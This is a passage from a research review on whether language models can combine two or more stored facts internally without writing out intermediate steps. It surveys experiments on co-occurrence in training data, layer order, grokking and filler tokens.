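The second-hop test may also miss some of what the network does, because it makes the state more likely to produce the name "Stevie", which may not be what the next lookup needs. Shi compared stating an entity with using it as a bridge in Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,302 facts that the model could answer. The logit lens placed the right entity among the top ten tokens for 78% of the facts at the point where the model states them, but for at most 0.1% in layers 8 to 26 at the end of a description that served as the bridge. The second-hop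 score could therefore be weak because the test pushes the state in an unhelpful direction.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the compositionality gap on two-step tasks. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, but did not improve between 70 and 405 billion, so size helps with composition, at least up to a point. These figures measure final answers, so they cannot show whether the second lookup itself improved.

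### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Most of this evidence comes from questions with only two hops. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using MQuAKE questions with two, three and four hops. Their main analysis kept only the questions where the model answered both the full question and every single-hop question correctly. A four-hop question has three bridge entities, and if the network resolves the hops in sequence, the first should appear well before the answer.

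They read the first bridge entity at the last token of the subject's name and the answer at the last token of the question. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable.

| | First bridge, Llama 3 8B | Answer, Llama 3 8B | First bridge, GPT-J-6B | Answer, GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| Three hops | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| Four hops | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

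On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer became readable at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge entity, which became readable at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. The network can hardly have completed four lookups by the fifth layer, so it must have reached the early answer some other way.

The reported averages for two-hop questions follow the expected order in both models, but many individual questions are exceptions. Among the 258 two-hop questions where both entities became readable in Llama 3 8B, the answer became readable first in 37%. The share was 46% for three-hop questions and 70% for four-hop questions.

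Some of these exceptions may be noise. A layer counts if even one generation names the entity, so a common answer such as a large country could turn up by chance. Liu and colleagues checked for this by discarding the 90% of generations least similar to the question. With this filter applied to the whole dataset, the four-hop averages in Llama 3 8B were 5.76 for the answer and 5.93 for the first bridge entity. The answer still appeared earlier on average, but the gap shrank from more than one layer to 0.17 layers. In GPT-J-6B, the answer did not appear before the first bridge entity on four-hop questions, with or without the filter.

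### Recall first, selection later

To explain the early answers, Liu and colleagues propose that multi-hop reasoning consists of broad recall followed by selection. In the lower layers, the MLPs retrieve many entities that fit the context, including some that belong to later hops. Attention in the higher layers then extracts the ones relevant to the answer. Recall can build up across tokens as well as layers. The last position has the whole question as context, so it may retrieve a likely answer before the network has identified the bridge entities.

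They express this as a sum over different routes to the answer. For a two-hop question q with relations r1 and r2, it becomes

P(e3 | q) ≈ P(stepwise | q) · P(e2 | e1, r1) · P(e3 | e2, r2) + P(direct | q) · P(e3 | direct, q) + other routes

The stepwise term has one factor for each hop, so it shrinks as questions get longer. If each lookup succeeds 80% of the time, two in a row succeed 64% of the time and four only 41%. The direct term does not shrink this way, which would explain why early answers are more common in longer questions. However, the paper does not estimate these probabilities, so the formula describes the proposal but does not test it.

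A direct route could come from an association between the subject and the answer. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer with part of the description missing. Liu and colleagues required only that the model answer the full question and its parts correctly, so their questions may allow the kind of shortcut that Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to exclude.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of both routes in Llama 3 3B. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite became readable in its intermediate states. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director was not readable there, even when the model gave the right year. Most examples showed either a strong signal for the intermediate step or almost none. A missing signal doesn't prove that the model skipped the step, because their methods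 can read only part of what a state contains.

The early answers in MQuAKE have the opposite problem, since an entity may be readable without affecting the output. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) makes this distinction for single facts. In its experiments on four architectures, information about the relation began to control the output in the middle layers, but the specific answer did so only in late layers. The answer could be available well before it controlled the output.

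To test for an effect, Liu and colleagues ran each question normally and then again with random noise added to the subject's name. They then repeated the normal run with one internal state replaced by its counterpart from the noisy run, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. A large fall means that the replaced state mattered.

In GPT-J-6B, replacing low-layer states at the last few tokens did more damage than replacing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. This is the strongest evidence for early use of the last tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject. That result fits the proposal poorly, because Llama 3 8B is the model in which the answer most clearly appeared before the first bridge entity.

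The intervention also can't isolate an early answer, because replacing a state removes everything in it that depends on the subject's name, which could include the name itself or a bridge entity. The results show that GPT-J-6B uses subject information at the end of the question from an early stage, but not that this information is already the answer. Liu and colleagues describe early recall as an "intuition-like" signal that can bias the final choice, and acknowledge that this is a hypothesis.

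Their account offers a second explanation of back-patching. A state from a high layer may already contain traces of the answer, so copying it to a lower layer could strengthen early recall without helping the network look up the second fact. This fits the Llama models, where patches at the end of the question repaired more failures than patches at the end of the description. It fits the Pythia models less well, because patching at the description worked better there.

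If the early answers come from a direct route, they have little bearing on the question about Russ, because that experiment's design excluded such a route.

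## Must the two facts have appeared together in training?

In the experiment on Russ and Hay, the documents about the marriage never mentioned the birthplace, so nothing in the training text connected Russ with Showing. According to the data explanation, the model failed because the two facts were separated, and it should have been able to answer at once if some documents had contained both.

Researchers use "co-occurrence" for three different things, and a finding about one of them need not apply to the others.

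| | What the training text contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Document co-occurrence | Both facts in one document | A biography names Hay as Russ's spouse and Showing as Hay's birthplace |
| Subject-answer co-occurrence | e1 and e3 in one document, with or without the bridge entity | A news item mentions that Russ once gave a concert in Showing |
| Compositional exposure | Each fact in some two-hop example, possibly with another partner | One example asks for the employer of Russ's spouse, and another asks for the birth city of Dan's boss, who happens to be Hay |

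A document that states both facts normally names both Russ and Showing, so document co-occurrence brings subject-answer co-occurrence with it. But a document can name both without stating both facts, as the news item does. Researchers who want to rule out both kinds of co-occurrence can therefore look for documents that mention e1 and e3 together. If there are none, almost certainly no document stated both facts.

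Compositional exposure is a separate requirement, because two facts can meet it without appearing in the same document. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that small transformers trained from scratch needed it for the second hop. The experiments below mostly concern the other two kinds of co-occurrence. Some put the facts together to test whether that is enough for a latent answer, and others keep them apart to test whether a model can produce one without co-occurrence.

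### Two invented facts in one document

Balesni and colleagues repeated their first experiment with one change. They put the two facts of each triplet into the same training document, always with the marriage before the birthplace. The split between training and test triplets stayed the same, so the training data did not include the two-hop question about Russ, but it did include documents that mentioned both Russ and Showing.

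Llama 3 8B Instruct scored zero when the facts were in separate documents. After training on shared documents, it answered some of the latent questions correctly, and its loss on the right answers fell below chance level. The model, the type of facts and the two-hop examples were the same in both experiments, so putting the facts in the same documents must have made the difference.

In ordinary text, other material usually separates two related facts. Balesni and colleagues imitated this in two ways. In one version, they inserted details about the couple, such as their heights and a shared hobby, and accuracy stayed about the same. In the other, they mixed in the facts of other triplets, so that a document first listed several marriages and then several birthplaces. With three other triplets, accuracy dropped to about 5%. With ten, accuracy was at chance but the loss was still better than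 chance, which they take as a sign that the model had learned some two-hop reasoning from these documents.

### How a shared document can link Russ to Showing

There is a simpler explanation for these results, which Balesni and colleagues raise themselves. When the birthplace has its own document, training raises

log p(e3 | e2, r2)

In other words, it makes "Showing" more likely after text about Hay's birth. When the marriage comes first in the same document, training instead raises

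log p(e3 | e1, r1, e2, r2)

Russ is now part of the text from which the model predicts "Showing". Hay's name alone is enough to predict the city, but Russ's name predicts it equally well, so training may strengthen a link from each name to Showing. The test question mentions Russ but not Hay, and a direct link from Russ to Showing would be enough to answer it without a second lookup.

This link can form only if Showing comes after Russ in the document, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The documents always state the marriage first because of the reversal curse, and that order also allows the direct link. Training on documents that give the birthplace first would be a useful comparison. If shared documents help a model compose facts, they should still help in that order, but a learned association from Russ to Showing should mostly disappear.

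In a public discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the model might have learned only which names and cities appear in the same documents. Such a model would beat a random guess over all cities even when a document contains several people, because it could pick one of the cities it had seen alongside Russ. The right baseline would be a random guess among those cities. One author agreed that the experiment lacked this baseline, and was sympathetic to the view that success when the two facts share a document probably doesn't count as true reasoning.

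We can roughly estimate the baseline by supposing that the model has stored exactly which cities appeared in a document with Russ and gives each the same probability.

| Other triplets in the document | Cities in the document | Accuracy from association alone | Loss from association alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 11 | 9% | 2.4 |

For comparison, a model that guesses evenly among 200 cities has a loss of about 5.3. The accuracy of about 5% with three other triplets is well below 25%, so even partial memory of the documents could explain it. A slight preference for the eleven cities that appeared with Russ could also explain the result with ten triplets, because it would lower the loss without making the right city the top guess.

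The same reader reran the version with three other triplets and got about 25% accuracy with one random seed. The reader believed the model was composing the facts in that run, and suggested that training sometimes strengthens a circuit for two-hop reasoning and sometimes one for memorising. An author confirmed that results varied widely between seeds. But a model would also score 25% by picking one of the four cities in the document at random, so the accuracy alone doesn't support the reader's conclusion.

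The reader also proposed counting how often the model's wrong answers come from the same document, which is a more informative measure. If the model names Showing much more often than each of the other three cities, it has learned more than a list of cities. This test works only if Russ always appears with the same three other triplets. If those triplets change between documents, Showing is the only city that always appears with Russ, and a model could learn to prefer it by association alone.

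Putting both facts in the same training document is therefore enough for a model to get some latent answers right. Whether it is enough for the model to compose the facts remains open, because whenever the facts shared a document in these experiments, the model could have learned a direct link between the subject and the answer.

### Both facts in the prompt

Two facts can also appear together in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B Instruct, without any fine-tuning. Each prompt contained the triplet for the question and ten others, with all the facts in random order. The model again answered some latent questions correctly.

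In this task, the model doesn't need to retrieve stored facts because attention can read both directly from the text. The layer in which an MLP might have stored them therefore doesn't matter, and training can't have linked Russ to Showing. But accuracy above zero isn't enough to show success, since a model that names any city in the prompt will be right about 9% of the time.

Other models fail even with a much easier prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 1 trillion tokens. The prompt gives the birth years of three people. For each of three other people, it gives only which of the first three was born in the same year. To answer a question about the birth year of one of the other three, the model has to identify the matching person among the first three and read off their birth year. The problem is seven short sentences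 long, and guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

Neither transformers nor linear models, which replace standard attention with a mechanism that needs less compute, reliably beat guessing. Changing the wording, answer format or kind of fact did not change this result. The first sign of two-hop reasoning appeared only at 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens.

The models needed no stored facts, so neither the order of stored facts nor their separation in the training text can explain this failure. The models seem not to have learned to use the result of one lookup as the subject of the next. Having both facts side by side is therefore not enough in general. Llama 3 8B has a similar number of parameters and may have done better because it was trained on far more text, but the two tests are too different to compare directly.

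### An invented fact joined to a real one

To test whether co-occurrence is necessary, an experiment has to keep the two facts apart in training and check whether the model can still combine them. Balesni and colleagues did this with pairs in which only the first fact was invented. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B Instruct that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. The model had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked it to name the creator of her favourite language without writing anything else first.

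The researchers built 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each. One set covered favourite programming languages, and the others linked fictional people to different kinds of real entities. They trained a separate model on each set, repeated this with three random seeds, and asked 63 types of two-hop question across the sets. The training data contained only the invented first-hop facts.

| | Average accuracy |
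|---|---|
| Invented first-hop facts | Over 99% |
| Real second-hop facts | About 65% |
| Two-hop questions, latent answer | About 20% |

The model needed to know both facts to combine them, so it could have scored at most about 65% without guessing. On that basis, it succeeded on roughly three in ten of the questions for which it knew both facts. The success rate varied widely by type of entity.

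The fictional people in this experiment did not exist when the model was pretrained, so no document could have contained both facts or linked Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to Martin Odersky. Latent composition therefore requires neither kind of co-occurrence. Feng and colleagues' experiments on invented residents and mayors, which also joined a new fact to a pretrained one, suggest the same.

Guessing cannot easily account for the 20%. A model that has learned 20 favourite languages might guess the creator of any one of them, but it would then be right only about one time in twenty, or more often if several languages share an answer. The loss is better evidence because the experiment compares it with the loss on shuffled answers from the same test set. A preference for common answers would lower both losses, but the loss on the correct answers was well below the loss on the shuffled ones.

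The paper's claim that no shortcut could have produced this result may be slightly too strong. In one of its examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A name like that could help the model guess the bridge entity in questions about a birth country, though not in questions about her favourite programming language.

Keeping the two facts in separate documents cannot by itself explain the complete failure in the first experiment. The facts about Russ and Hay never shared a document, but neither did the facts about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen and Scala in the later experiment, where the model did not fail completely. The training procedures also differed, since the model saw its facts in 30 wordings in the first experiment and in only one wording, repeated over 20 epochs, in the later one. However, Balesni and colleagues found that the learning rate,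 the number of epochs and the paraphrases did not explain the difference in latent performance.

The remaining difference is that one fact came from pretraining. That fact may have appeared there in other compositions, or the model may have stored it more than once. Scala had certainly appeared in many more contexts than Hay. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities. Balesni and colleagues describe the success as surprising.

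### Real facts whose subject and answer never shared a document

With real facts, latent performance depends heavily on the kind of question. Balesni and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on questions from the dataset behind *Hopping Too Late*, counting only questions for which a model knew both facts. Many of the models had zero latent accuracy in more than half of the question categories. When they could write a chain of thought, most models had at least partial success in most categories.

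Some of these zeros may reflect small samples, since each model received 1,500 questions across many categories. A model with a 20% chance of answering each question correctly will get five out of five wrong about a third of the time. But the contrast with chain of thought on the same questions suggests that much of the pattern is real. Balesni and colleagues speculated that the successful categories might be those in which the two facts had appeared together during pretraining.

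Yang and colleagues provide a way to check this, because they removed the questions whose subject and answer might have shared a document. They began with about 100,000 pairs of facts from Wikidata and applied several filters:

- They searched six public training corpora, with about 4.8 billion unique documents, for every known name of e1 together with every known name of e3. A single match was enough to remove the question.
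- They removed questions in which some other well-known fact linked the subject to the answer. The question about Scarlett Johansson and the Summer Olympics fails here, because the answer, the United States, is also the country where she was born.
- They removed questions in which the subject's name gives away the bridge entity. The University of Washington, for example, is easy to place in the United States.

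The resulting dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions. To ensure that both facts could be found, each question's e1 had to appear with e2 in at least one document, and e2 with e3.

The researchers also tested each model separately by asking the question again without the subject ("the year the person was born") and without the whole description ("the year"). They excluded the question if the model still answered correctly, because it might have been guessing. They also excluded replies that named the bridge entity before the answer or listed several candidates. Finally, they took the remaining questions for which the model knew both single facts and measured the share it answered correctly.

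| | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the dataset | 166 | 6,975 | 7,232 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is based. The university is in Cambodia, whose anthem is "Nokor Reach". A typical year question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year Ryan Cayabyab was born. The overall figures are low mainly because 96% of the questions in the dataset have a year as the bridge.

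The results for countries are strong evidence that models can compose real facts without subject-answer co-occurrence. They rest on at most 166 questions, but luck could not produce a score above 80%. The filter also could not check the private training data of Claude or GPT-4o, so Yang and colleagues used Google Search to look for the subject and answer together on the web, and removed any further country questions with a match. Only five models had at least 30 questions left to score, and their share of correct answers fell by an average of only 3% of its original value.

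A search for names can still miss some links. A page might call the university by a name that Wikidata doesn't list. A model might also connect the university with the anthem, "Nokor Reach", through Phnom Penh, if many texts mention the university with the city and others mention the city with the anthem. That would not be the two-hop reasoning the question calls for, but the model would still have combined information from separate documents.

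OLMo 7B offers a more exact test because its training sequences are public. Yang and colleagues indexed all of them and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same sequence. They tested 557 versions of the model saved during pretraining. For 110 questions, the model knew both facts at some point and did not appear to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts.

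A model is more likely to get an occasional lucky answer when it attempts the same question hundreds of times, so 13 successes are not many. The order of learning makes luck less plausible, but it would be stronger evidence if the model had learned the single facts late in training, when few attempts remained. The test is mainly useful because it relies on a complete record of what the model had read instead of an estimate.

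Co-occurrence may still matter in practice. Yang and colleagues found that for 85% of the questions in an older dataset about celebrities, the subject and answer appeared together in at least one public document. They also made a version of SOCRATES without the filters but with almost the same mix of question types, and models scored about three times as high on it on average.

That factor of three does not measure the effect of co-occurrence alone. The unfiltered version also kept questions that a model could guess and replies that named the bridge entity. Subjects and answers that appear together are also probably better known, and a model may combine facts about well-known entities more easily, even without using a direct link.

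The gap between countries and years is harder for the data explanation to account for. Both groups passed the same filter, so neither kind of co-occurrence can explain why models succeed on one and nearly always fail on the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that country facts may have appeared in compositions more often during pretraining, but they describe this as untested. They also applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B and found that the bridge entity became readable more often when it was a country than when it was a year. At least some failures on year questions may therefore begin with the first hop, before the model would use the second fact.

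### Newer models and extra tokens

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o date from 2024. Ryan Greenblatt's January 2026 post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested later models on questions that join facts in unusual ways. One question asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.

| | Two hops | Three hops |
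|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Guessing would score far below 60% on a question like this. Most people die between 50 and 100, which leaves dozens of possible elements, and no single age is common enough to be a safe guess. The model is also unlikely to have memorised the answer, because few documents are likely to mention Tesla and radon together. These questions are less protected against shortcuts than those in SOCRATES, where a search of billions of documents supports the same assumption, but their unusual combinations of facts give some protection.

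The drop from two hops to three is consistent with models succeeding or failing independently at each join, where the result of one lookup feeds into the next. A two-hop question has one join and a three-hop question has two. If Gemini 3 Pro manages each join 60% of the time, it should answer 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the three-hop questions. The same calculation gives about 10% for Opus 4. Both predictions are slightly above the real scores. This is only a rough check, because the longer questions also involve more facts that a model might not know.

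The Tesla question has a number as its bridge, and the 2024 models did worst when the bridge was a number. The datasets differ too much to measure the improvement, but the near-total failure on year questions was evidently not caused by a fixed limit of the transformer design.

Part of the success came from extra text. Greenblatt added filler tokens, which have no relevant content, between the question and the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites Greenblatt's finding that counting from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect.

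Brauer and colleagues found smaller gains in two large open-weights models. They tested the models on 637 two-hop questions about spelling, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The capital is Chandigarh, so the answer is "h". A row of dots after the question raised accuracy from 61% to 70% in DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% in Kimi K2. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved only from 43% to 47%.

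These spelling questions are a weak test of co-occurrence, because any document that names Chandigarh as the capital of Haryana also contains the letters of the answer. They are more useful as evidence about the extra tokens. Filler helped in the experiments only when it came between the question and the answer. This is consistent with the model using filler tokens to work on the question, since a token cannot attend to text that comes after it. Asking the model to reason silently is not a substitute for filler. When Yang and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step without writing it down, and hinted that it should use the person's birth year, it scored only 6.1%.

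Filler tokens such as dots give a model more positions to work with but no more layers. Information moves only up the stack, so it can pass through at most as many layers as the network has before the answer appears, however many dots the prompt contains. When the model writes out an intermediate step, the written tokens can carry the result back to the first layer. A dot can't do this because it is the same token whatever the model has worked out.

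The internal states fit this description. On a task with systems of equations, Brauer and colleagues compared DeepSeek V3's internal states when it used dots, written steps or neither. When the model wrote out its steps, each intermediate value became readable just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in the same order across the layers as when it used neither, but they were spread over many positions. Replacing the states at the dots with those from another question moved that question's answer much higher in the model's ranking, so the model was using what it had computed there.

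This limits what filler could fix under the layer-order explanation. Suppose a model can retrieve a person's spouse only in layer 20 and a birthplace only in layer 10. Those depths are the same at every position, including the dots, so the birthplace lookup still comes too early however many dots are added. If adding dots corrects the answer to a two-hop question, something other than layer order must have caused the failure on that question.

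Late resolution, by contrast, might be reduced if several positions work on the first hop at once and later ones combine their results. A model that normally identifies the bridge entity in layer 18 might then do so by layer 14, which would give the second lookup four more layers to run. The reported gains are compatible with this explanation, but also with the model getting a clearer signal from having more positions to read.

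## Must each fact have been used in some composition?

Yang and colleagues suspected that models do better with countries than with years because country facts appeared in more compositions during pretraining. The example of Russ's spouse and Dan's boss involves four facts: Russ's spouse is Hay, Hay was born in Showing, Hay works for the firm Tide, and Dan's boss is Hay. Suppose each fact has its own training document and the training text also contains two composed sentences.

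| Composed sentence | Facts it combines |
|---|---|
| Russ's spouse works for Tide. | Russ's spouse is Hay; Hay works for Tide |
| Dan's boss was born in Showing. | Dan's boss is Hay; Hay was born in Showing |

The test question asks where Russ's spouse was born. No document states both the marriage and the birthplace, and none mentions both Russ and Showing. But training has paired the marriage, as a first hop, with a different second fact, and the birthplace, as a second hop, with a different first fact.

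### Composition after very long training

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested compositional exposure by training an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 entities, along with two-hop examples. They kept 5% of the facts out of every two-hop training example. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* later used the same design. Wang and colleagues' main run had 273,600 two-hop examples, or 7.2 for each in-distribution fact. These covered about 38% of the two-hop questions that can be built from those facts, which left many new combinations for testing.

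The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, its accuracy on new combinations of in-distribution facts never rose above 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training, and accuracy slowly climbed to almost 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. On questions that combined two held-out facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

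Grokking speed depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to single facts. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed made no difference. With 18 two-hop examples per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it finished fitting the training data, although at that ratio the training data already covers about 95% of possible questions. Larger models needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern.

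Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the ratio by counting what the network has to store. It can memorise the answer to every two-hop example, or store single facts and combine them. In the main run, memorising requires storing 40,000 single facts plus 273,600 answers. Composing requires the 40,000 single facts plus a second copy of up to 38,000 of them in the upper layers, for use as second hops. Training penalises large weights, so over time it favours the solution that stores less. A stronger penalty sped up grokking, as expected under this explanation.

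The same count applies to the first experiment on Russ and Hay. The 450 triplets in its two-hop training data contain 900 single facts and 450 two-hop answers, so memorising takes 1,350 items. Composing also takes 1,350, because the model needs the 900 facts plus second copies of the 450 birthplaces. By this rough measure, composing would have saved the model no storage. This supports what Balesni and colleagues concede, that their ratio may have put too little pressure on the models to compose.

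### Why the upper layers lack the held-out facts

Each question in this experiment is a sequence of three tokens: the subject, the first relation and the second relation. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to trace how the trained network answers. The lower layers retrieve the first fact, and by layer 5 the bridge entity is present at the position of the first relation. Layers 5 to 8 then retrieve the second fact. During grokking, that layer-5 state's influence on the final answer grew from very weak to strong, which suggests the network was gradually building the second hop in its upper layers.

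For held-out facts, the state at layer 5 still represented the right bridge entity, so the first hop worked. According to Wang and colleagues, the second hop failed because training does not push the network to store a fact in the upper layers unless a two-hop example uses it there. The lower layers are enough to answer a question about a single fact.

This connects the data explanation to the layer-order explanation. The network fails for the reason given in the same-band version, but the training data determined where it stored the fact.

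Two further results support this account. In the first, the network compared two entities, for example by age. Again, some of the facts, here 10%, appeared in training only on their own, but the network learned to compare those too. A comparison needs two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, and Wang and colleagues found that the network did both at the same time in its lower layers. It could therefore use facts that had never appeared in a comparison, because it never had to find them in its higher layers.

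For the second result, Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers the same weights as the first four, so any fact stored in the lower half of the network was also available in the upper half. The network then learned to combine held-out facts, though much more slowly than in-distribution ones. Later looped transformers, such as those in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), also reuse layers.

The training data still contained no two-hop example with a held-out fact, so not every transformer needs such examples to combine a fact with another. In a standard transformer, training on these examples seems to be how a fact usually reaches the upper layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports another way, which is to teach held-out facts to the upper layers directly.

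### Exposure matters most for the second hop

Wang and colleagues' test questions used either two held-out facts or none. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same data but also tested questions with only one held-out fact. The network first memorised its training data and then learned to answer new combinations of in-distribution facts. Much later, it began to answer questions where only the first hop was held out (OI). It never learned to answer questions where the second hop was held out (IO and OO).

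A more precise test removed certain facts from the second position in every two-hop example. These facts still appeared on their own and as first hops. The network consistently failed questions that needed them as second hops, but its other answers were unaffected. Facts that appeared more often as second hops also became usable earlier.

In the four-fact example, a sentence about the mayor of Hay's birth city would not help with the question about Russ, because the sentence uses Hay's birthplace as the first hop and answering the question requires it as the second.

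The late success on OI questions appeared when 80% of the facts were in-distribution, but not when 50% or 30% were. It also disappeared when Ye and colleagues removed the in-distribution facts in their single form. They explain that many in-distribution facts lead to the same bridge entity, and the internal states representing that entity gradually become similar. If a held-out fact produces a state that joins this cluster, the upper layers can use it. Before that happened, the logit lens could already identify the bridge entity in 81% of the states from held-out facts, so a readable state was not enough for the upper layers to use it. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, by contrast, reports that first-hop facts also needed exposure in the first-hop position.

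The network could answer new three-hop questions only if the second and third facts were in-distribution. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the same late stage on two-hop questions, but its OI accuracy fluctuated widely.

The models asked about Russ could not use this route. Hay had never been the bridge entity in a two-hop example, so there was no cluster of usable states for Hay to join.

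### People whose facts were never composed

The experiments so far used meaningless symbols. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) used ordinary sentences instead. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer, city of work, friend and enemy. Pretraining included composed text about half of these people, the exposed half. The other half appeared only in biographies that state single facts. Each person's friend and enemy came from the same half as that person, so no unexposed person could be a bridge entity in the composed text.

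Karmim and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 Small and a Llama-style model from scratch, each with about 124 million parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on one-hop and two-hop questions about three quarters of the exposed people. They tested the models on the remaining exposed people and all the unexposed ones.

GPT-2 trained without any composed text recalled 97% of the single facts about unexposed people but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues then compared nine additions to the pretraining text. One added only single facts, rewritten as triples (entity, relation, value). The others added composed facts as sentences, triples or both. Some of this text named the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford," and some left it out, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford."

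| Added text | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people: GPT-2 | Llama-style | One-hop accuracy, unexposed people: GPT-2 | Llama-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sentences, bridge omitted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Sentences, bridge named | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Triples, bridge omitted | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Triples, bridge named | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
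| Triples, both versions | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Sentences, both versions | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Sentences and triples, both versions | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| All formats | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

For unexposed people, two-hop accuracy never rose above 2% in either model. In some conditions, this was partly because the models had forgotten the single facts. GPT-2 recalled only 37% to 48% of them when the added text consisted of composed triples, perhaps because biographies then made up only 30% of each training batch. But forgetting can't explain the whole failure. With triples that omitted the bridge, the Llama-style model recalled 99% of the single facts about unexposed people but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions correctly.

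The sentences that name the bridge entity directly test co-occurrence. "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" states both facts in one short sentence, which includes the subject and the answer. Accuracy was still 0.02, even on the questions used for fine-tuning, so co-occurrence alone is not enough for a model to combine two facts, at least in models of this size.

This seems to conflict with the result of Balesni and colleagues, whose Llama 3 8B model answered some latent questions after training on shared documents. One possible reason is that Delia Crane's own biography also states her birthplace. Once the model has read her name, it can predict "Ashford" without using Marcus Halloway's, so linking him to the city would barely improve its predictions. In Balesni and colleagues' shared documents, Hay's birthplace always came after a mention of Russ. Their model was also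 much larger and already pretrained.

The success with exposed people is harder to interpret because the models may have recalled some answers from pretraining. Karmim and colleagues kept the test people out of the two-hop fine-tuning, but they don't report removing composed text about those people from the pretraining data. A sentence such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" already contains the answer to a two-hop question.

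The amount of text makes this plausible. Each person has 16 possible two-hop facts, so the exposed half has 800,000. The sentences without the bridge added about 70 million distinct tokens, or nearly 90 per fact, which is enough to state each one several times.

The scores also suggest that GPT-2 wasn't composing the facts. With the best format, it correctly named an exposed person's friend only 60% of the time, but its overall two-hop accuracy was 76%. When Karmim and colleagues counted only questions for which the model had answered both one-hop questions correctly, its two-hop accuracy fell to 60%. If the model were composing the facts, it should have done better on those questions. Accuracy fell this way for all six formats that included text without the bridge. The comparison isn't exact, because the paper's one-hop scores differ slightly between analyses.

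So the gap between 0.76 and 0.01 may be partly due to the model having already read the answers in one case but not the other. Karmim and colleagues call exposure during pretraining a necessary condition for implicit multi-hop reasoning, but they also suggest that the added text produced associations specific to each person instead of a reusable ability to compose. Three-hop accuracy is consistent with that suggestion, since it stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 even for exposed people. The experiment confirms that knowing the single facts was not enough. It is weaker evidence on whether exposure helps a model combine facts in a new way, which Wang and colleagues did show by testing unseen combinations.

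### Longer chains need many more examples

Even when a network has had some exposure to every fact, it may need a great many examples to learn to compose them. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about invented people and on questions with two, three or four hops. The training text included all the single facts, and each test question used a new combination of relations and people. The table gives the smallest number of training questions tested that brought accuracy above 80%. The figure in brackets is the share of all possible questions with that number of hops.

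| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 people, 10 relations | 4,000 (80%) | 20,000 (40%) | 80,000 (16%) |
| 500 people, 20 relations | 20,000 (50%) | 200,000 (25%) | 2,000,000 (12.5%) |

The number of examples grew steeply, but more slowly than the number of possible questions. Yao and colleagues started at the two-hop figures, so fewer examples might have been enough.

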